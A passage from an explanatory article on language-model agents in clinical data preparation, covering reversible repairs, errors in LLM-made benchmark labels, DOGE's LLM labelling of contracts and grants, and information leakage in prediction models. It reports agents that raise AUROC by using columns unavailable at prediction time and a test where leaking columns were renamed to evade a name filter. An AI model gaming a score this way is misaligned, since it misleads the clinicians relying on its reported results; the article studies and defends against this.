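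These are historical results for simple fixed methods, and a language-model agent might do better or worse. *Data Quality Awareness* (2024), a survey from the same year, still listed the effect of cleaning on fairness as a question for future research, and also asked whether existing methods can be adapted or new ones are needed. A hospital can check its own pipeline with fairly little work by having the agent report, for each group, the share of values it changed and the model's recall with and without the cleaning.

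### Making every repair reversible

Some wrong repairs will get through, so someone must be able to undo them. *Can LLMs Clean Up Your Mess?* (2026), a survey of data preparation with language models, concludes that cleaning agents lack effective safeguards against invented corrections and the build-up of errors. A partial remedy is a reversible script, a program that saves the original value before changing it. For the invented potassium file, its log might start like this:

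| Step | Sample | Old value | New value | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 218 | 7.4 | blank | Burst cells |
| 2 | 218 | blank | 4.3 | Second sample after 40 minutes |
| 3 | 571 | 6.9 | blank | Burst cells, no second sample |

To undo the changes, the program restores each old value in the log, working from the last step to the first. The order matters when a cell has changed twice. Sample 218 returns to blank and then to 7.4, but starting from the first step would leave it blank. The script should mark unwanted rows as excluded and keep them in the file, so that exclusions can also be undone.

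CliMB-DC restores an earlier copy of the whole table, but a log also allows finer corrections. If the technician finds that the pigment measurements were faulty for one week, the agent can reverse only the repairs that relied on them, then rerun the later steps.

Fadlallah reports that all 72 runs that were supposed to execute a reversible script did so. This test is easy to pass, since the most cautious agent made no repairs to the corrupted data and so had nothing to reverse. A better test is to run the script, undo it, and check that every cell matches the original table.

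### Repair, flag, keep or escalate

Fadlallah sorts cleaning decisions into six classes, from safe repair to rejecting a proposed repair. For most purposes, four actions are enough. The agent can repair a value, flag it without inventing a replacement, keep it, or escalate the decision to a person. The choice depends on what is known about the value, and the fact that a value is unusual is not evidence that it is wrong.

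| What the agent knows | Action | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| There is good evidence that the value is real | Keep | Potassium of 7.1 from a clear sample |
| The value is wrong, and the records give one correct replacement | Repair, and save the original | Potassium of 7.4, with 4.3 from a second sample |
| The value is wrong, and the correct one is unknown | Flag; save the original and give the model a blank marked "spoiled" | Potassium of 6.9 with no second sample |
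| The value may be wrong, and the answer could affect many rows or a group of patients | Escalate, and change nothing in the meantime | Creatinine readings that all drop sharply in March |
| The value may be wrong, but little depends on it | Flag, and leave the value as it is | One patient's height, in a model that barely uses height |

When many values share a problem, the agent should ask about the pattern once, because the expert has little time. For the potassium file, a good question would be: "Ten results are above 6.5. Does the laboratory record which samples had burst cells?" If it does, the agent can handle all ten without asking about each one. If it doesn't, the agent should keep all ten. The three spoiled results will add some noise to the model, but the agent can't delete them without also deleting the seven emergencies.

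## Assigning labels and checking them

Sometimes the column a model needs doesn't exist yet. At the invented hospital, smoking history appears only in the doctors' notes, so the agent has to read the notes for about 20,000 stays and label each patient a smoker or a non-smoker. Once a team uses these labels to train or score a model, they become reference labels, which are the answers treated as correct. A wrong label is hard to notice from the model's score, because the score only measures agreement with the labels.

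### Extracting facts, then applying a rule

A language model can read the notes and give a label in one step, but two steps are easier to check. The model first extracts the relevant facts, and a fixed rule then turns them into a label. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, write this as

xᵢ = f(C, qᵢ) and y = g(x₁, x₂, …, xₘ)

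Here C is the patient's notes, qᵢ is a question about one fact, f is the person or model that reads the notes, g is the rule, and y is the label. Their example is the LACE score, which estimates the risk that a patient will die or return to hospital soon after discharge. For a 72-year-old man with heart failure, it works like this:

| Question | Fact in the notes | Points |
|---|---|---|
| How long was the stay? | 4 days | 4 |
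| How did he arrive? | As an emergency | 3 |
| How serious are his other illnesses? | 2 on a standard index | 2 |
| How many emergency visits in the last six months? | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | 11 |

A doctor who thinks a score of 11 is too high can look for the line that is wrong. If the model gave only the total, she would have to calculate the score herself.

### How each step goes wrong

*MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used this two-step design to build a benchmark of 55 common medical calculations. GPT-3.5 looked for suitable patient notes, GPT-4 extracted the facts, and a Python program for each calculation produced the reference label. Where the search found no suitable notes, clinicians or templates supplied them. The benchmark has 1,047 test cases and 10,053 training cases. Ye and colleagues later found three kinds of error in the labels.

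Some came from misread values. One question asked for the albumin-corrected anion gap, a measure of excess acid in the blood, for a man with diabetes. GPT-4 mistook his haemoglobin, 17.1 g/dL, for albumin, a protein whose normal level is around 4. The program then subtracted chloride and bicarbonate from sodium and corrected for albumin:

(136 − 101 − 5) + 2.5 × (4 − 17.1) = −2.75

With a normal albumin level, the answer would be 30, which fits a patient whose blood was dangerously acidic. The notes don't give his albumin, so the correct label is "unknown".

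Other errors came from the rule. The Glasgow Coma Scale adds points for eye opening, speech and movement, but the benchmark's program counted one value twice. A patient who scores 2, 2 and 4 has a total of 8, which usually counts as a severe brain injury. Counting speech twice raises the total to 10, which counts as moderate. Both totals are possible on the scale, so a check for impossible values wouldn't find the mistake.

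The third kind is a question that can't be answered from the notes. High blood sugar draws water into the blood and dilutes the sodium, and doctors use a formula to correct for this. The benchmark applied that formula to a woman whose blood sugar was dangerously low, at 33 mg/dL, and gave 139.392 as the correct answer. The arithmetic is right, but the formula doesn't apply to her because her blood sugar wasn't high.

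An error in the rule can do more damage than a misread value because it affects every similar patient. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, found over 20 errors in the benchmark's programs. In one program, a misspelling of "liver disease" meant that patients with the condition received no points for it. The program ran normally, but an expert could have exposed the error by calculating the score by hand for one patient with liver disease.

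A program can catch some misread values, but others need a person to check them. Khandekar and colleagues print a sample from an early screening step in which the model gave a patient's bilirubin, a blood measurement, as 0.34 centimetres, which was the thickness of his gallbladder wall. A program can reject that value because of its unit. The same output also gave his pulse of 110 as his blood pressure, and since 110 is an ordinary blood pressure, someone would have to compare it with the notes to find the error.

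Medical professionals checked and corrected the extracted values in the test set but not in the training set. They missed the haemoglobin error, which is in the test set. Even a perfect check of the extracted values would not have caught the faulty programs.

### A three-phase audit

Ye and colleagues wanted to find the bad labels without asking physicians to recalculate all 1,047 test cases. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a newer model than the one that had extracted the facts, for the audit and the recalculation:

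| Phase | What the reviewer saw | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Notes, question, original label and how the benchmark derived it | Look for a clinically important mistake | 279 labels flagged (26.6%) |
| Recalculation | Notes and question | Calculate a new label or answer "unknown" | 887 new labels, 286 of them in conflict with the original |
| Physicians' review | Notes and question, in most cases | Calculate the score for 50 disputed cases | Agreement with 10 original and 37 new labels |

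Before any recalculation, one physician picked seven labels flagged in the audit and agreed with the model's criticism of all seven. The model then recalculated labels without seeing the originals, which kept it from anchoring on them. It could search the web for the current scoring rule and run code for the arithmetic.

Each case went through five separate runs. In the audit, Ye and colleagues flagged a label if it drew objections in at least four runs. In the recalculation, they accepted a new label if at least four runs gave the same answer, or if three did and a fourth came within 5% (within a day for dates). That left 160 cases undecided.

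Such a vote removes random mistakes very well. If each run had a 20% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least four wrong runs would be

5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.007

or under 1%. But the runs all came from one model with the same instructions. If it misunderstands a scoring rule, it may do so five times and win the vote, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge.

They then counted an original label as a likely error if it differed from the new one by more than 5% of the larger value, or if the new label was "unknown". There were 220 cases of the first kind and 66 of the second, so 286 of the 1,047 test labels (27.3%) were likely wrong or impossible to calculate. Ye and colleagues describe this as a minimum because the undecided cases probably contain more errors, but the true number could be lower, since some of the 286 original labels may be right. The audit's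 similar total of 26.6% is only weak support, because the same model produced it.

### Why 20% and 74% don't describe the dataset

The physicians agreed with 20% of the original labels and 74% of the new ones, but these rates apply only to cases chosen because the two labels differed. One researcher ranked the cases by how far apart the labels were, treating "unknown" as the greatest possible disagreement, and sampled 50 from that list. Three of the paper's authors, all physicians, divided the sample by specialty, with one physician reviewing each case. They could consult references and answer "unknown".

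The two labels agreed in 601 of the 887 cases with a new label, and in those cases the physicians would mostly accept both or reject both. If they accepted both in all 601, and the 50 cases were typical of the 286 disputed ones, the physicians would agree with 658 original labels (74%) and 813 new ones (92%). Neither assumption is safe, because the 50 cases were probably more extreme than the other disputed ones and nobody has asked physicians about the 601. Still, the calculation shows how much the agreement rates depend on which cases physicians review.

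Ye and colleagues also estimated the average label error across all 1,047 test cases. For each disputed case with a numerical answer, they divided the gap between a label and the physician's answer by the average size of the two numbers. The mean was 72.7% for the original labels and 20.1% for the new ones. For the whole test set, they estimated about 20% for the original labels and at most 9% for the new ones. They assumed that the two labels nearly match in the 761 unflagged cases, but 160 of these are the undecided cases, which have no accepted new label. The true figures could therefore be quite different.

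With only 50 cases, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 11–33% for the original labels and 60–84% for the new ones. They don't overlap, so it is fairly clear that the new labels were better on the disputed cases.

### Questions with more than one good answer

Physicians can also disagree for good reasons. Many of the notes follow a patient for weeks or months, and the question doesn't specify whether the score should describe the patient on arrival, at the worst point or at discharge.

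Scoring rules also change. To compare opioids, doctors convert each dose to an equivalent dose of morphine. For someone taking 70 mg of methadone a day, the result is 840 mg under older American guidance, which multiplies the dose by 12, and 329 mg under current guidance, which multiplies it by 4.7. Some states still seem to use the older rule. A label of 840 is therefore correct only if the clinic follows the older guidance, and a pharmacist there could confirm which one applies for all patients at once.

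An expert should therefore choose the date and the version of the rule before the model labels anything. Writing the rule down also helps the model. When Krohn-Grimberghe added the scoring rules to the prompt, the accuracy of one mid-range model, GLM-4.6V, rose from 51.9% to 81.5%.

### Good models with poor scores

Wrong reference labels make good models look worse than they are. In February 2026, Ye and colleagues tested four leading models on the 887 cases. The models got 62.5–69.4% right when scored against the original labels, and their accuracy was 16–23 percentage points higher when scored against the corrected ones.

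A model that gave the new label every time would match the original label in only 601 of the 887 cases, or 68%. The four models already matched the original labels at close to that rate, so scoring against those labels could hardly have shown any further improvement.

The size of the correction is less certain, because most of the corrected labels came from Gemini. Other language models may misread notes in the same way Gemini does, which would raise their scores without making them more accurate. Ye and colleagues used physicians' answers where they had them, but these covered only 50 of the 887 labels.

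The benchmark's creators have since released corrected editions, and more recent work has begun to use them. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) avoids the original edition because audits found errors in it. The corrected editions have problems too. Krohn-Grimberghe tested GPT-5.2 on 198 cases from one corrected edition, all of which a weaker model had failed. GPT-5.2 failed 58 of them, and a review attributed 19 of those failures to the reference labels or the scoring.

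### Training on the wrong labels

A wrong label does more harm when a model learns from it. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards good answers. The program gave each answer 0.1 for a readable format and 0.9 for matching the label. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely.

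Suppose a training case resembles the one with the misread haemoglobin. Seven of the eight answers are "unknown", which is correct, and one is −2.75.

| Label | Reward for −2.75 | Reward for "unknown" | Average reward | Answer that becomes more likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.75 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.21 | −2.75 |
| Unknown | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.89 | "Unknown" |

With the wrong label, training rewards the model for repeating GPT-4's mistake.

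The two copies trained on the same 4,593 cases with the same settings, one using the original labels and the other using labels that Gemini had recalculated. Before training, both scored 28% on the physicians' 50 cases.

| Test | Trained on original labels | Trained on recalculated labels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 disputed cases, scored against physicians' answers | 38.4% | 51.9% | 13.5 points |
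| 887 test cases, scored against recalculated labels | 62.6% | 71.4% | About 9 points |
| Three other medical test sets | – | – | About 1 point |

The 13.5-point gap is good evidence that the labels matter, but it overstates how much they matter in general. It comes from the cases where the two sets of labels differed most, and it amounts to about seven cases out of 50. The reported interval of 10.6–16.6 points is too narrow for so few cases and seems to show mainly how much the results varied over the last third of training. The 887-case test also favours the copy trained on recalculated labels, because the same method produced the test's labels. On the three other sets, which included two revised editions of the benchmark, the gap was small but consistently in the same direction.

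No physician had checked either set of training labels. The recalculated labels were better because a newer model produced them, using search, code, and a vote between runs, and it was allowed to answer "unknown". The experiment shows that unchecked labels from the older process did damage, and that a newer model repaired some of it without a physician. Physicians were needed to show that the new labels were better. Gemini had already narrowed the cases for them from 1,047 to 286, which left more time for the difficult ones, but this narrowing can't reveal an error that both sets of labels share.

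### When labels change a statistical result

Labels can also mislead a researcher who never trains a model. Suppose the hospital wants to know whether smokers die more often during their stay. It has 2,000 patients, half of them smokers, and a language model assigns the labels.

| Labels | Deaths among "smokers" | Deaths among "non-smokers" | Apparent conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 120 of 1,000 (12.0%) | 80 of 1,000 (8.0%) | Smokers die more often |
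| 20% wrong at random | 112 of 1,000 (11.2%) | 88 of 1,000 (8.8%) | No clear difference |
| Half of the smokers who died labelled as non-smokers | 60 of 940 (6.4%) | 140 of 1,060 (13.2%) | Smokers die less often |

Random errors mix the two groups and shrink the gap between them. If smoking had no effect, a gap as large as the one in the top row would appear by chance about 0.3% of the time. For the middle row the figure is 7%, above the usual limit of 5%, so many researchers would report no effect.

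The errors in the bottom row could arise if many of the smokers who died were unconscious on arrival, so nobody could ask them about smoking, and the model labeled patients with missing histories "non-smoker". These labels reverse the conclusion even though they are 97% accurate, with only 60 of the 2,000 wrong. The labels in the middle row are only 80% accurate but do less harm, so a researcher who looks only at accuracy would choose the worse set. A nurse in the emergency department could explain why the histories are missing, and the model could then label those patients "unknown".

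*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) measures how easily the choice of model and prompt for labelling data can lead to wrong conclusions. Its labelling tasks include judging whether a message is polite, whether a post contains hate speech, and which political side a news article favours. A wrong conclusion can be an effect that doesn't exist, a real effect that the analysis misses, or an effect in the wrong direction. A researcher free to choose any model and prompt could reach a wrong conclusion in 96.3% of cases, or 66.5% if limited to the top models.

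These percentages describe what is possible, and a typical choice of model and prompt will go wrong less often. A correct conclusion was also possible in 98.9% of cases, or 95.1% with only the top models. The danger is that a researcher can try several prompts, see the result of each, and keep the one that supports the theory, perhaps believing in good faith that this is improving the prompt. It is safer to have an expert label a random sample first, choose the prompt that best matches those labels, and only then look at the study's result. Comparing the errors in each group, such as patients who died and patients who survived, would expose the problem with the smokers.

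### Labels on government contracts and grants

Public bodies have used such labels to decide what to cut. In March 2025 the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for former soldiers, was reviewing its contracts under an executive order that gave it 30 days. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body then run by Elon Musk, wrote a program to help. He had no experience in healthcare or government. ProPublica obtained the code and reported in June 2025 that it had flagged more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable", meaning the VA could cancel them.

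The program worked in the same two steps as the medical benchmark. A language model extracted facts such as the contract's value, then applied a rule about whether the work directly supported patient care. ProPublica found errors in both steps:

| Step | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Extracting facts | The model read only the first 10,000 characters of each document. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. |
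| Applying the rule | The prompt didn't define terms such as "core medical/benefits". The model flagged internet service for VA offices because it was too far removed from patient care. |
| Missing information | For one contract, the model marked every field "not found" and still called it munchable. The contract was for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients. |

Reliable contract values were already in public databases, so the model didn't need to extract them. Preventing the other errors required someone who knew how a hospital works. A ward manager could have explained that nurses need working lifts, and labelling that contract "unknown" would have sent it to a person.

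Accounts differ on how far the VA acted on the labels. ProPublica found that the VA had since cancelled at least two dozen contracts on the list, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine for cancer research. Lavingia said that staff had corrected the incorrect values and that people reviewed every contract before the VA ended it. The VA also described several rounds of review by its staff. Employees told ProPublica that they sometimes had little time to defend a contract, in one case just a few hours, but this was before Lavingia's program existed. The VA therefore used badly made labels to decide which contracts to look at, but it is unclear whether it cancelled any because of them.

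A case about research grants provides stronger evidence of influence. In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities, a US agency that funds scholarship, ended more than 1,400 grants. A former DOGE employee testified that he had used ChatGPT to find grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). According to the Miami Herald, he did not define DEI in his prompts and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. The answers went into a spreadsheet alongside recommendations from the agency's own staff. SDNY Blog reports that a federal judge found that DOGE officials had "exercised decisive authority" over which grants to end, and ruled the terminations unconstitutional. The judge objected to the purpose of the terminations and to the officials' lack of authority to make them, so the ruling would stand even if every label had been accurate.

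## Excluding information that arrives after the prediction

Even with correct labels, a model is useless if it depends on information that doctors don't yet have when they need its answer. The usual example is length of stay. Suppose the records of 1,000 former patients at the invented hospital look like this:

| Length of stay | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 days | 700 | 7 | 1% |
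| 6 to 14 days | 250 | 15 | 6% |
| Over 14 days | 50 | 18 | 36% |

A search for the best score will keep this column, because patients who stay over two weeks die 36 times as often as those who leave within five days. But the model works only for patients who have already left, because only then is their full length of stay known. A new patient has been in the hospital for zero days, so the model puts every new patient in the top row and estimates a 1% risk of death, although 4% of them will die.

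Whether a column leaks depends on the prediction time, which is when the model must make its prediction. The LACE score can use length of stay because it estimates what will happen after discharge. A model that runs at admission can't use it, and neither can one that runs 24 hours later, because the final length of stay is still unknown and everybody still in the hospital has stayed exactly one day so far.

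### The availability rule

A model may use a field only if its value was available by the prediction time. Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LeakBench*, a set of tests for agents that build clinical models, write this as

Aⱼ = 1 if tⱼ ≤ t_pred, and 0 otherwise

where tⱼ is the time at which field j becomes available and t_pred is the prediction time. Agents also build new fields out of old ones, and for these the rule is

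A_derived = min(A₁, A₂, …, Aₘ)

so one late source is enough to exclude the result. A severity score that combines age, the first lactate value and ICU days gets min(1, 1, 0) = 0, even though two of its three sources are fine.

It takes some care to decide when a value became available, because hospital data often carry two times. MIMIC, a public database of records from a hospital in Boston, stores both for each laboratory result. The chart time is usually when someone took the sample, and the store time is when staff could see the result. If a nurse draws blood 23.5 hours after admission and the laboratory reports at hour 25, a model that runs at hour 24 can't have the result, but an agent that filters on chart time will let it in. For the invented hospital, the rule gives:

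| Field | When staff could see it | Usable at admission | Usable at 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | On arrival | yes | yes |
| Route code | On arrival | yes | yes |
| First lactate | Hour 3 | no | yes |
| Creatinine from a sample taken at hour 23.5 | Hour 25 | no | no |
| Highest lactate of the whole stay | At discharge | no | no |
| ICU days | At discharge | no | no |
| Score built from age, first lactate and ICU days | At discharge | no | no |

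The agent can still use the highest lactate, provided it calculates the value only from results that the laboratory stored in the first 24 hours. Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, advise extracting both the sample time and the storage time wherever they differ. The sample time is still the right one for defining an outcome, such as the hour when a patient's kidneys began to fail.

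### Diagnosis codes that arrive after discharge

Diagnosis codes are easy to include by mistake because they look like facts about the patient. Hospitals use them largely for billing, and staff finalise them only after the patient has left. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to predict death in hospital from these codes alone. They used 422,534 admissions from MIMIC-IV, a recent edition of the Boston database. The AUROCs were between 0.971 and 0.976, higher than those of published models that also used many other kinds of data.

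Some of the most influential codes were nearly synonyms for the outcome, such as "brain death", "cardiac arrest" and "encounter for palliative care". A clinician would exclude these immediately. But one model also relied on a code for a superficial injury to the cornea, the surface of the eye. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that doctors record such a minor problem mainly when a patient is fairly stable, so the code predicts survival. Someone looking only for columns whose names suggest death would miss this code, but checking when the hospital recorded each column would catch it along with the rest.

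Human researchers often make this mistake. Ramadan and colleagues reviewed 100 prediction studies that used MIMIC data, starting with the most cited. Of the 92 that predicted an event during the same admission, 37 (40.2%) used that admission's diagnosis codes, despite a warning in the database's documentation. An agent that imitates published work will therefore find many examples of this mistake. Codes from earlier admissions are usually safe, so a model can still use a patient's earlier diabetes diagnosis.

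### Naming the leaking columns

The simplest remedy is for an expert to say which columns to leave out. The lung cancer experiment by Saveliev and colleagues tests this. The agents had to predict who would develop lung cancer, and when, from data such as smoking, age and earlier illnesses. Two columns, "time_to_lung_cancer" and "time_to_death_lung_cancer", record events that happen after a doctor assesses a smoker. In some runs, a person excluded these columns for the agent. Each row of the table covers five runs, and a dash means there were no such runs or no score.

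| System | Help | Valid runs | C-index when valid | C-index when invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Interpreter | None | 0% | – | 0.625 |
| Data Interpreter | Leaking columns excluded | 80% | 0.738 | 0.995 |
| OpenHands | None | 0% | – | – |
| OpenHands | Told to use a Cox model | 0% | – | 0.496 |
| OpenHands | Leaking columns excluded | 80% | 0.500 | – |
| LAMBDA | None | 40% | 0.689 | 0.887 |
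| CliMB-DC without coordinator or tools | None | 0% | – | 0.765 |
| CliMB-DC without coordinator or tools | Leaking columns excluded | 80% | 0.809 | – |
| CliMB-DC without coordinator | None | 0% | – | 0.871 |
| CliMB-DC | None listed | 100% | 0.848 | – |

The full version of CliMB-DC had one more valid run than each of the three systems that started without the leaking columns. A system that succeeds in 80% of runs would get five successes in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The full version may therefore be no more reliable on this task than a simpler system with the right columns.

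The choice of system matters more for the quality of the model. Without the leaking columns, OpenHands had a C-index of 0.500, which is no better than guessing, so its "valid" runs were of no use to a doctor. Data Interpreter reached 0.738, the reduced CliMB-DC 0.809 and the full version 0.848.

The full system found the columns without being told, but in a study of lung cancer, the name "time_to_lung_cancer" makes it nearly obvious that the column holds information from after the prediction. The name "ICU days" doesn't make this clear, so the nurse would probably have to tell the system.

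The C-index of 0.995 comes from the one Data Interpreter run in which leakage returned after the columns were removed. Saveliev and colleagues don't explain how it returned. Excluding a column at the start is therefore not enough, and someone should also check that the finished model uses none of the excluded columns.

A score of 0.995 would make most people suspicious, but other leaking runs had ordinary scores, so a modest score doesn't prove that a pipeline is free of leakage. Data Interpreter averaged 0.625 with the leaking columns available, lower than its score without them. In 60% of the runs with the leaking columns, it compressed the columns in a way that made the model worse.

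### Telling the agent when it must predict

An expert who doesn't know every column can still say when the model will run. Bao and colleagues tested whether that is enough. All their tasks are about death in hospital, and they used three sets of data:

| Data | Admissions | Death rate | Prediction time | Examples of fields that arrive too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial records from several hospitals | Generated by a program | About 8% | Admission | Length of stay, procedures, later complications |
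| MIMIC-IV | 430,731 | 2.0% | 24 hours after admission | Length of stay, procedures, late laboratory results |
| Records from 12 Chinese hospitals | 1,793,961 | 0.52% | Admission | Length of stay, procedures, diagnoses that arose during the stay |

The main experiment used the artificial records, in which three columns leak by design. Each agent explored the data with Python, then submitted its choice of columns and model. A run counted as leaking if the agent chose any column that would be unavailable at admission. In August 2026, Bao and colleagues ran two older models ten times under each of four conditions. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

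| What the agent was told | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise AUROC (no prediction time given) | 10 of 10 (69–100%) | 10 of 10 (69–100%) |
| Predict at admission and use nothing later | 9 of 10 (55–100%) | 4 of 10 (12–74%) |
| The same, with a warning that a program will check for leaks | 5 of 10 (19–81%) | 0 of 10 (0–31%) |
| Maximise AUROC subject to the check, and revise after its feedback | 0 of 10 (0–31%) | 0 of 10 (0–31%) |

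DeepSeek-V3 almost completely ignored the instruction, and GPT-4o followed it in six of ten runs. In September, the researchers repeated the first two conditions with DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and GPT-6 Astra. On this task, both models leaked in all ten runs when told only to maximise the score, and in none of ten when one sentence from a clinician told them to predict at admission.

Finding no leaks in ten runs is still compatible with a true leak rate of up to 31%. The September batch of DeepSeek runs was also a second attempt. In the first attempt, the agent had fewer steps, and nine of its 20 answers were unreadable. All three readable answers leaked without the instruction, and none of the eight readable answers leaked with it. Even if the two unreadable answers from runs with the instruction had leaked, the rate would have been two in ten, so using the second batch instead of the first doesn't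 change the conclusion much.

Claude Fable 5.1 did not leak in either condition. It confirmed that the late columns raised the AUROC, then left them out because their values would not be known at admission. This shows that a model can work out the prediction time without help. However, there were only three runs per condition, so the true leak rate could be as high as 71%, and the runs used different software. In an earlier test with a different setup, another Claude model leaked in all four runs.

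The comparison can't show that newer models obey and older ones don't, because the software and settings changed along with the models, and no transcripts survive from August. The results without a prediction time are more consistent. Four small models that ran on the researchers' own machines also leaked under both prompts they received. So did a simple program with no language model, which repeatedly adds whichever column raises the score most. The goal of raising the score creates the pressure to leak, and an agent that is never told the prediction time isn't disobeying anyone when it leaks.

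Another small experiment compared ways of correcting an agent that had already leaked. Qwen2.5-14B, one of the small models, made three attempts with each kind of feedback:

| Feedback | Attempts that removed the leak | AUPRC without leaking columns |
|---|---|---|
| "Try again" | 0 of 3 | 0.273 |
| "The check failed" | 0 of 3 | 0.332 |
| The prediction-time rule, with no columns named | 3 of 3 | 0.226 |
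| The names of the leaking columns | 3 of 3 | 0.261 |

The rule alone was enough, though in two attempts the agent also dropped some legitimate columns and its model got slightly worse. The first two AUPRCs were calculated after the leaks were removed, but the hospital would have received the leaking models. An expert who knows the exact columns should name them, but stating the principle is much better than giving a warning.

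### Why the usual score hides the fault

On MIMIC-IV, the leaking columns raised AUPRC by 0.38 but AUROC by only 0.07. The gap arises because few patients die. Suppose 200 of 10,000 patients die, and two models each flag half of these deaths:

| | Without the leak | With the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths flagged | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 |
| Survivors flagged by mistake | 900 of 9,800 (9.2%) | 100 of 9,800 (1.0%) |
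| Precision | 10% | 50% |

AUROC depends on false alarms as a share of the 9,800 survivors, so removing 800 false alarms changes it little. AUPRC rises much more because it depends on precision, and there are only 100 correct alarms. If precision were 10% without the leak and 50% with it at every level of recall, the leak would add 0.40 to AUPRC and 0.08 to AUROC, close to what happened on the real data. Someone who sees AUROC rise from 0.86 to 0.93 may think the agent has found a better model.

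The leak made the model look more useful to doctors than it was. If doctors act whenever the predicted risk of death exceeds 5%, a standard measure called net benefit counts one point for each death flagged and subtracts 1/19 of a point for each false alarm. On MIMIC-IV, the leaking model had an apparent net benefit of 13.8 points per 1,000 patients, compared with 8.5 for the same pipeline without the leak.

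Telling the agent to maximise AUPRC doesn't keep it from using leaking columns, because they raise that score even more. When Bao and colleagues gave the simple column-adding program this goal, it chose every leaking column in all ten runs, as it had with AUROC. AUPRC is more useful for checking a finished model. The agent can retrain the same pipeline without a suspicious column and report how far the AUPRC falls. The expert can use a large fall to decide which column to ask about first, but it doesn't prove a leak, since removing a good legitimate predictor would cause one too.

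### Tracing each column to its sources

A hospital could give the agent's software a list of forbidden names, such as "length of stay". This fails as soon as the agent renames a column or builds a new one from it. Bao and colleagues instead check provenance, the record of which source columns and steps produced a value. The check has four steps:

1. List every column that the model uses.
2. For each one, find the source columns that went into it.
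3. Look up whether each source was available at the prediction time, and apply the minimum rule.
4. If the agent gave no sources for a column it built, treat that column as unavailable.

To compare the provenance check with a list of column names, the researchers disguised the leaking columns by renaming them. Length of stay, for example, became "severity_index". The list had caught the leak in all ten runs under the original names but caught it in none under the new ones. The provenance check caught it every time. It also caught a column called "composite_risk" into which the researchers had merged a leaking column.

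They then applied several defences to the same leaking choice of columns:

| Defence | AUPRC of the delivered model | Works after renaming | Works for columns built from a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.466 (with the leak) | no | no |
| Delete columns with forbidden names | 0.277 | no | no |
| Remove late columns before the agent starts | 0.292 | yes | yes |
| Refuse any model that leaks | No model | yes | yes |
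| Trace the sources, drop leaking columns and retrain | 0.277 | yes | yes |

Removing the late columns beforehand gave the best model, probably because the search then wasted no choices on columns that would later be removed. This is the simplest form of static integration, and it is sensible when somebody already knows which columns are late. Tracing requires someone to label the availability of every source column, so Bao and colleagues are a little generous in counting it as an advantage that nobody has to draw up a forbidden list. Tracing does save work, because the expert labels each raw column once and the program then works out the availability of everything the agent builds from them.

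Informative column names can also help an agent avoid a leak. Qwen2.5-14B chose a leaking column in three of five runs with the original names, and in all five usable runs with meaningless or misleading names. Another five runs with changed names crashed or gave no readable answer, so the evidence is weak, but it is another reason to give the agent a data dictionary.

The provenance check relies on the agent's declaration of its data sources. If an agent declares that its risk score comes from age and lactate, but its code also reads length of stay, the score will still pass. The check also misses leaks in data preparation, such as when the agent rescales a column using the average of training and test patients together. Working out the sources from the code that ran is safer, and *LeakBench* can do this when the agent writes its own code. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025)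 gives a rough idea of how much the code helps. It tested whether a language model could tell if automated research projects contained data leakage. The model was right 45.5% of the time when it saw only the finished paper, and 80.0% when it also saw the logs and code.

### When the availability labels are wrong

The provenance check made no mistakes on 90 test cases. This shows that the program applies its labels correctly, but the labels are the researchers' own, and no independent clinicians have confirmed them yet. A study in which experts judge 22 submissions is under way. Until its results are available, Bao and colleagues call *LeakBench* a testbed rather than a validated benchmark.

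In the Chinese records, a diagnosis counts as available at admission if the hospital marked it as "present on admission". But Ramadan and colleagues point out that, under American rules, staff add this mark only after they have assigned the diagnosis codes. The mark means that the patient had the disease on arrival, even if no doctor knew about it yet. Someone may come in with unexplained stomach pain and learn the next day that it is appendicitis. If the Chinese hospitals work the same way, some of the "clean" diagnoses also leak, and the AUPRC of 0.126 that remained after the researchers removed the known leaks is still too high.

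A clinician who checks the labels therefore needs help from someone who knows the hospital's software. Ramadan and colleagues recommend involving both and using the time when the system stored each value. They also suggest that every published model come with a short statement of where each kind of variable comes from and when it becomes available. An agent could draft this statement from its provenance record, and the two experts could correct it.

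A field can pass the availability rule and still be useless. Albu and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to withdraw care, after which staff disconnect the patient's ventilator. If staff record this at once, a model that runs ten minutes later is allowed to use it, and will correctly predict that the patient is about to die, which everyone at the bedside already knows. They suggest changing the outcome, for instance by counting a transfer to palliative care as well as death, so that the model has to warn staff before the decision.

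## Choosing what the expert reviews and what to show them

The clinician now has a long list to review, including odd potassium results, disputed labels and columns whose values may arrive too late, but she still has only 20 minutes. An agent produces results much faster than she can check them, so someone has to decide which ones she reviews and what information accompanies them.

### Four ways to spend the time

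Suppose that 2,000 of the 20,000 smoking labels the agent assigned from doctors' notes are wrong. The clinician would need 167 hours to check every label at 30 seconds each, and she would still overlook some errors. Three other strategies take less time, but each misses different errors.

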